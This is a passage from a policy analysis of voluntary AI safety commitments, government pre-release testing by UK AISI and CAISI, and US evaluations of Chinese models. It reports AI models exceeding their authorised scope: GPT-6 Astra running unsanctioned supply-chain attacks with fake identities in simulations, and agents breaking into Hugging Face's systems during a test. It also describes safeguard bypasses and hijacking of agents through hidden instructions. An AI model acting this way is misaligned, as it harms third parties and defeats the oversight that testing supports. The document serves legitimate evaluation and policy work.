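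The critics have the better argument about the companies. India could easily have asked the seven returning signatories to report on their Seoul promises while keeping its whole development agenda. None of the twelve documents on the official list has a title that suggests such a review. India's success in attracting signatures is also less impressive than it looks, because governments more readily endorse a text that requires little of them, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued about treaties. The United States endorsed the declaration at a summit where its representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI.

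Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes the non-profit's plans for the summit, which include further work on AI assurance (ways of checking claims about AI systems). Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland start talks on an institution that would independently audit AI models, similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. These are proposals from outside groups, and what Switzerland will ask of companies remains open.

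Governments also have more places to meet than they did in 2023. Over about six weeks in the summer of 2026, frontier AI executives joined G7 leaders at Évian in France, and the United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). With so many meetings, a company can easily make a promise at one and not be asked about it at the next.

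### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In principle, a standing request for information avoids that problem. The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, as K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* notes, and later added a voluntary questionnaire for companies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the questionnaire. Anyone who develops or uses AI systems can respond, from firms with fewer than ten employees to frontier developers.

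Version 2.0 of the form mixes tick-boxes with written answers. Companies say how they classify risks, how they look for weaknesses before and after release, and whether they share incident reports. If they use outside testers, they also say whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. Other questions cover privacy, copyright, the security of test environments, and rewards for people who report problems.

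One question covers who has authority to release a model, what evidence that person needs, who must approve the decision and what safeguards must be in place first. This comes close to what Hodes found missing in New Delhi. Outsiders would learn more about how a company makes safety decisions from a full answer than from either of the New Delhi promises.

The form also refers to commitments from both summits, citing New Delhi in a box on multilingual testing and Seoul in a question about severe risks. The severe-risk question is less demanding than the Seoul commitment. Companies promised at Seoul to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, but on the form they explain when they might consider a risk "unreasonable", and those without formal thresholds can describe their general decision process instead. A signatory that never wrote the framework it promised at Seoul could still give an acceptable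 answer.

Standard questions make companies easier to compare, as they did in the Toxic Release Inventory, but factories had to report quantities, whereas a company can tick "internal red teaming" on this form whether it spent a week on it or six months. A few answers are meant to include web addresses, such as those on reward programmes, but most are a company's own description of its work. In the compliance model set out earlier, this kind of reporting raises q only a little, because a false or generous answer would be hard to notice.

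No study appears to have shown that answering the questionnaire changed what a developer does. As with other voluntary programmes, the companies that respond may be the ones that already have good practices. Repeated answers from the same company would help show whether the questionnaire had an effect, particularly if the company reported a new practice soon after the OECD started asking about it. But the OECD has revised the questionnaire at least once, which makes early and late answers harder to compare.

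### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported beforehand that he would not offer his own views. A royal official said he wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international questions, then held further confidential talks with the participants.

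The summit produced ten principles, as Constantin (2026) reported on 4 December in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for prudence at the frontier, for human accountability and for a fair sharing of benefits and burdens. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) adds that humans should keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions.

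It is not clear that any company signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, but does not list signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which is much weaker than promising to follow them.

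The King is Britain's head of state, but ministers hold executive power. He cannot regulate a company or have its models tested, so his invitation carried no threat of compulsion. British ministers could still adopt the principles as policy, although the Ditchley Foundation says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Its director, James Arroyo, said the gathering would not have been possible without the King's "unique convening power". That may well be true, but the White House and the British government had also persuaded these companies to attend meetings, and had obtained more specific promises from them.

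That leaves reputation as the only obvious reason for a company to follow the principles, and they are too general for anyone to identify a breach. "Prudence at the frontier" does not specify which model a developer should delay or which test it should run. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers now had to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. If companies published commitments in that much detail, outsiders could check whether they had kept them.

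## Government testing of models before release

A government that tests a model itself does not have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. Two government bodies test leading American models before release: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Both have obtained models through voluntary agreements with developers.

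### How voluntary testing works

Testing starts with a written agreement. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first two with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were memoranda of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they provided for access to major new models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, pointed out that the full agreements were not public. The announcement also did not specify what kind of result would call for action, or what would happen if a company ignored a result.

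The developer then decides how much the testers can see. Ordinary users reach a model only through its safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and separate programs that block them. If a model refuses a question about a virus, the user can't tell whether it could have answered. Testers therefore often receive a version with weaker safeguards or none, to measure the underlying ability, and a protected version, to check whether the safeguards hold. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI, including prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policies on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models it uses as monitors. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes, whose testers could also watch the scores Anthropic's classifiers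 gave each exchange.

Testers check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and they try to get past its safeguards. UK AISI also tests whether a model will do harmful things nobody asked it to do.

The developer sees the test results, and officials from other agencies may too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentions testing in classified settings and a task force of experts from across government. The public sees only what the tester or the developer publishes.

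Neither NIST announcement mentions a government right to delay a release, and testing can end only days before launch. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), UK AISI ran its cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. If the tests had found a serious problem, OpenAI would have had four days to decide whether to postpone the launch.

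### From Bletchley to the agreements of 2026

Around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, leading developers promised to let UK AISI test their models. Haven found that they kept this promise unevenly. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any before launch, when testing is more useful but also more inconvenient for the developer.

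Anthropic's Jack Clark told Politico in April 2024 that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Some of the difficulties were practical. A company has to let outsiders use an unreleased model without exposing it to theft, and fit their work into its launch schedule. The government has to hire people who understand these systems, while leading researchers in industry can earn nearly $1 million a year. The difficulties could evidently be overcome, since Anthropic had provided access by June.

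In August 2024 the US institute, which the Biden administration had set up after the president's executive order on AI, signed its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported pre-release testing by the institute. NIST said the tests would build on the White House commitments. The memoranda filled a gap in those 2023 commitments, which included outside red-teaming but did not specify who would do it. The US institute also planned to work with UK AISI on feedback to the companies.

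The agreements survived the change of president, but the government changed their purpose. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and presented the new name as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI then renegotiated the agreements to fit his instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. In 2024 NIST had described the agreements as supporting research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks. By 2026 it emphasised national security and said the agreements would also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

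On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. xAI took part even though it had never publicly signed the White House commitments. Meta was not among the five companies with announced agreements, although SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part.

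The companies may have agreed for several reasons. A day before the announcement, the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models, and an executive order on the subject followed in June. The companies must have started negotiating before that report, but they may well have already known what officials were considering. SecureWorld also suggests that companies benefit commercially from taking part, because they help define what counts as safe AI and encourage customers to think that AI needs expert security testing. Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck told the publication that this stimulates demand in a market where fear has always driven sales.

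CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. It has published few of the results. The total shows that companies do hand over their models, but not how long each evaluation took, what CAISI found or whether the company responded.

### What the companies repaired

The best evidence that testing changes anything comes from the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025.

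CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and continued to test it after its release in July 2025. It found two previously unreported security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless, but then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

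UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer. Starting in May 2025, the institute tried to break OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The two teams met about once a week, and each time OpenAI strengthened a safeguard, UK AISI tried again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI describes several kinds of fixes, including product changes and further classifier training, but does not say whether every report led to one. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that anyone trying to defeat them would probably trigger enough warnings to lose their account.

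Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic repaired them. One finding led Anthropic to redesign the safeguard rather than patch it, because the underlying weakness would have allowed other attacks. Government testing thus helped improve a safeguard that Anthropic had built partly because of its own safety framework.

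These accounts are not independent of the institutes, because the government and the companies were vouching for each other and both wanted the arrangement to look productive. Both companies published on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI welcomed their posts the same day in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. NIST later cited the posts when it said that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements. The accounts are still probably accurate about the repairs they describe, since they are specific and the companies had to admit that government staff had beaten their defences. They are less informative about any weaknesses the companies chose not to fix.

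It's harder to know whether the companies would have found the same flaws without the government. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic also pays members of the public who find weaknesses. Private testers can also get flaws fixed. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. It reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused the dangerous requests in one test. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair strengthened the backup safeguards.

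Government testers have some expertise that a private group may lack. Both companies mention their knowledge of national security, and CAISI needed specialists in conventional hacking as well as in AI to show that the flaws in ChatGPT Agent mattered. OpenAI says outside experts help it spot problems it "might otherwise miss". For the more difficult findings, government testing probably led to fixes that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

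### Repairs and release decisions

Fixing a model is a much smaller concession than withholding it. No developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld or delayed a model because of a voluntary government test. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, but this does not show that its tests kept them from release, since a company may hold back a model for many reasons, including that it is still in development.

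The compliance model set out earlier suggests why repairs are more common. A fix that takes a day has a very low C and gives the developer a safer product, but delaying a flagship model by a month could cost a lot of revenue and let a rival launch first. If the test result stays private, q is close to zero, since hardly anyone would know that the company had released the model despite a warning.

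In summer 2026, OpenAI said that preliminary tests of an upcoming model, Astra, could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It based the rating on benchmarks and expert assessments and did not mention a government tester.

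OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after an accident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Both decisions show that a frontier developer will sometimes slow down, but OpenAI attributed them to its own tests and to the accident. UK AISI also tested Astra before release and could have influenced OpenAI privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

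### The published evaluations of Astra

UK AISI published two sets of results on the Astra models in autumn 2026. The order of events matters for judging the effect of these results.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | UK AISI publishes tests of whether GPT-6 Astra makes attacks nobody asked for |
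| 10–13 November | UK AISI runs its cyber tests on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | UK AISI publishes cyber tests of both models |

#### The December report

The December tests used Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks). UK AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. UK AISI protected the network well and, unlike in its earlier ranges, planted no route for attackers, so a model had to find weaknesses the designers had not intended.

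| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen before in its ranges. The models succeeded in all twelve runs, so their true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

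Other networks could be harder for the models to attack, because nobody was defending Zero Energy during the tests and a setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on.

UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. They bear most directly on one of the two conditions in OpenAI's definition, that a model given only a general goal can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. But OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra this rating three months before the report. OpenAI might have seen some results for GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, but it hardly needed them to give a more capable successor the same rating. The report therefore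 confirmed a decision OpenAI had already made, and there is no sign that it changed the company's conduct. Disagreeing with a lower rating from OpenAI would have been a harder test of the institute's influence.

The report may have mattered more to people outside OpenAI. The National Cyber Security Centre used the occasion to tell organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A company deciding how much to spend on security has good reason to trust a government test more than a developer's description of its own product.

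Zero Energy has also lost some of its value as a measure. Both Astra models succeed every time, so the range can now distinguish models of their class only by speed and cost. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive. UK AISI expects to test other companies' frontier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Until it does, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or OpenAI was simply the first company whose models UK AISI tested on the range.

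#### The September report

The earlier results were less flattering to OpenAI. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether it would attack targets outside them. UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches organisations by corrupting software they rely on. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated software projects. UK AISI had again switched off the safeguards that would normally block such behaviour, and the model touched no real systems.

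OpenAI had given a different impression when it released the model. In *Safety overview* (2026), it said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. One of its tests tempted models to break into the systems around a difficult exercise instead of solving it. Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI tested how the model treated the systems surrounding the exercise, while UK AISI simulated a wider world that included other people's software, and a model may learn to behave well in one setting but not the other. This is a strong argument for having a second tester, because a reader who saw only OpenAI's summary would conclude that the new model behaved better than the old one, but in UK AISI's simulations it behaved worse.

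OpenAI disclosed UK AISI's alignment tests in a section of the long *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which it published at release, but the short summary does not mention them. UK AISI published its own report 25 days after the release, too late for customers to consider it when they first adopted the model.

### Can a dependent tester criticise?

A government tester that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to soften its criticism. If UK AISI embarrasses a company, the company can legally give it less access or later access next time. A tester is most tempted to stay quiet about a problem nobody else knows about, because nobody would notice the omission.

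Events in autumn 2026 count against the simplest version of this worry. Six weeks after UK AISI published the unflattering September results, OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release with the safeguards off, so the institute evidently did not lose its access by publishing criticism. The December report is weaker evidence of independence, since a developer may not mind publicity about its model beating a government's hardest test.

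But one episode with one company isn't conclusive. Both reports described what the models did without their safeguards, so neither implied that the product on sale was unsafe. UK AISI would find it more awkward to report that a company had released a model with inadequate safeguards. In the 2025 cases, the companies described their weaknesses themselves, after making repairs.

CAISI's record is harder to judge because it has published little about American models. It has published evaluations of Chinese models, but it did not need their developers' goodwill to test them. A detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker, but that risk does not rule out publishing a list of the models CAISI has tested, when it tested them, and whether the developers fixed what it found. Even this would raise q, the chance that somebody notices when a company ignores a warning.

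Government testers depend on politicians as well as companies. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld. In 2026 it lost a new director, Collin Burns, after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job. An institute that tests frontier models needs people who have worked at companies like these, so similar objections are likely to recur.

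The case for keeping testing voluntary is that cooperation gives testers access they could not easily get through legal compulsion. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the institutes at critical times, and OpenAI built special versions of its systems for UK AISI to attack. AISI says its work benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A law could require a company to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to get candid explanations from its engineers of where they think the defences are weakest.

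Legal powers and cooperation can exist together. American nuclear operators opened their plants to inspectors from their own industry body, with an official regulator to back it up. A law could guarantee the tester access to models and the right to publish its findings, and leave more detailed cooperation to agreement. Some developers might welcome such a law. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI as part of a single national safety regime. It would obviously benefit from dealing with one federal tester instead of many states, but its position makes it hard to argue that any legal basis for testing would destroy cooperation.

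### Britain's plans for a law

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 signalled that it wanted to go beyond voluntary agreements and set legally binding rules for the few companies at the frontier, Haven reported that September. It had not carried out its plan to put testing on a legal footing by December 2026, when UK AISI was still a research organisation inside a government department.

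A law could have fixed several weaknesses in the voluntary system. It could have set a minimum testing period before release, so that the institute did not receive a model only days before launch, and required companies to reply in writing to each serious finding. A law would have given Britain less power over the release itself, because the leading developers are American and could have launched a model elsewhere first.

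The lack of a law also provides some evidence about why companies cooperate. In 2024 it was unclear whether OpenAI had given UK AISI any model before release. By 2025 OpenAI was giving the institute prototypes and internal documents, and in 2026 it let the institute test its most capable models without safeguards. Cooperation deepened even though Britain had not passed the promised law, so the threat of that law was probably not the main reason. The value of free expert testing is a more likely explanation, perhaps together with pressure from Washington.

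## Published American evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results. CAISI depends on American developers for access to their unreleased models, but it needs no permission to test models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China), because they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

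### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it built with universities and other federal agencies.

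| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Capability | The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those using American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models |
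| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI's political test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS.

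The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He was plainly addressing potential customers. CAISI also warned of risks to consumers and application developers, but its announcement did not ask DeepSeek to fix anything. That summer, by contrast, CAISI had reported flaws in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI, which fixed them.

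### Which models to compare

Lutnick's description of DeepSeek as "far behind" was fair for only some tasks. It also depended on comparing DeepSeek with the best American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, which customers could not download. A business that wanted to run a model on its own computers could consider OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The scores below are percentages from a table CAISI published in December 2025.

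| Benchmark | Best of GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
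| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 scored lower than the best closed model on all eight benchmarks, though only slightly lower on general knowledge. It scored higher than gpt-oss on six of the eight.

Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the cheaper American model in the cost comparison as GPT-5 mini. CAISI chose to match the models by performance rather than size, which is sensible for a customer who only wants a task done. The comparison is less useful for estimating costs for a company that runs an open model on its own hardware, since such a company doesn't pay the developer for each query.

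CAISI explained its choice of American models for comparison more fully in 2026, though it did not present this as a reply to critics. For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (a short piece of text), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This time DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

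CAISI's finding that a Chinese rival was better value makes its work more credible, because the centre has a political reason to favour American models. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the centre's duties include helping "to ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An agency interested only in promoting American products would probably not have announced such a finding.

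### How far behind?

CAISI also estimated how far V4 Pro lagged behind the American frontier. It used a statistical method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI chose the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, then put ability on a scale where each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

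In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was level with models only two months old. CAISI said that it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and that some of its tests were not public. Private tests are an advantage of government testing because developers can't easily train a model to do well on them.

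The size of the lag still depends on what the tests cover. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### From weakness to danger

CAISI's other reports came out at irregular intervals as Chinese companies released new models.

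| Published | Model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to an American model six months older |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Well below the leading American models at cyberattacks, with safeguards that did not stop it attempting them |
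| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. K3 completed an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network in one of ten attempts.

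By September 2026, American officials were more worried that Z.ai's models were too strong. A year earlier, Lutnick had told customers that DeepSeek's were too weak to rely on. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, much as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

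The second kind of warning may partly defeat its purpose. When the American government reports that GLM-5.2 is probably the best open-weight model, it in effect recommends the model to customers and tells attackers which one to download.

### Testing models that users run themselves

A developer can run separate screening programs on its own service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the behaviour built into it unless they add safeguards.

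In the security tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added safeguards, but tested the American models through cloud services with their public safeguards on. CAISI acknowledged that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security.

This comparison is unfair as a measure of how well the companies trained their models. It is fairer as a description of what a customer gets by downloading a model without adding safeguards, though a careful business could add its own filters, and some hosting companies may already do so. Testing each Chinese model both as a bare download and through the developer's service would have been more useful. The tests could also make open models look safer than they are, because a user can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore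 treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models.

Even under these conditions, GLM-5.2 did fairly well. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

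### Did the developers respond?

The public record gives no clear sign that DeepSeek or Moonshot changed a safeguard or published more because of CAISI's reports. CAISI's report on DeepSeek's V4 Pro did not cover security, so it can't show whether DeepSeek had improved since its first evaluation, though the GLM-5.2 assessment includes some security results for V4 Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models CAISI tested, even though CAISI had publicly criticised DeepSeek and Moonshot and had not yet published an evaluation of Z.ai. If criticism were driving improvement, we might expect the companies CAISI had criticised to be ahead, but Z.ai could have learned from what CAISI wrote about its rivals.

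CAISI also found that Z.ai had published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber capability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI had published its first evaluation of a competitor more than eight months before GLM-5.2 came out, but this had evidently not persuaded Z.ai to release equivalent results.

The best candidate for an effect of these evaluations is Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks for safety checks, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. CAISI had criticised the safeguards of the model's predecessor the month before. But nothing ties the delay to CAISI, and Z.ai had other reasons for caution. The Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, according to Axios' *A Chinese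 lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The checks did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once its weights were public.

Weak safeguards can attract customers. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because safeguards had stopped American models from helping.

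### Did customers and government buyers respond?

American businesses used more Chinese models after the evaluations. In October 2025, just after CAISI published its DeepSeek results, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) described Chinese models gaining popularity in the United States in July 2026 because they were affordable and efficient. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were increasingly adopting Chinese models, and that much of this use was hard to track.

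Download figures don't show whether adoption would have grown faster without the warnings. CAISI counted a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models after January 2025, but that rise came before its first report. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, but CAISI had not yet published its Kimi report, and R1 had been an exceptional success.

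CAISI's findings also reached businesses through Congress. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote to Airbnb to ask about its use of Chinese AI, citing the DeepSeek evaluation and research by the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike. The evaluation probably did not start the inquiry, since Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) says the committee chairmen pointed to Chesky's remark as their main concern, but it gave them official evidence to put to a company. A letter from Congress may worry an American business much more than a benchmark score, especially if further inquiries could follow.

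The House committees' letter to the delivery company DoorDash acknowledged that Chinese open models could offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). A company using a model to sort customer messages may reasonably decide that those benefits outweigh a warning about hijacking.

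Government buyers had heard warnings about DeepSeek long before CAISI published its evaluation in September 2025. Italy, Australia and Texas restricted DeepSeek's app in the first weeks of that year. In April, the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) called the company a "profound threat" and said the app sent data to China. CAISI's evaluation cannot have caused any of these steps. It also examined a different problem, how easily the model can be hijacked, which may remain even if a government runs the model on its own servers to keep data from going to China.

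CAISI later gained a more direct route to government buyers. NIST announced that CAISI had signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI systems during procurement. A developer could lose a sale because of a poor result, but the agreement does not itself ban Chinese models. In their November 2026 report, the committees were still recommending that the government "set durable rules".

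### What Chinese companies promised at home

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close government ties. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for risks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. DeepSeek was not among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so the domestic alliance obtained a promise from it that the organisers of the international summit had not.

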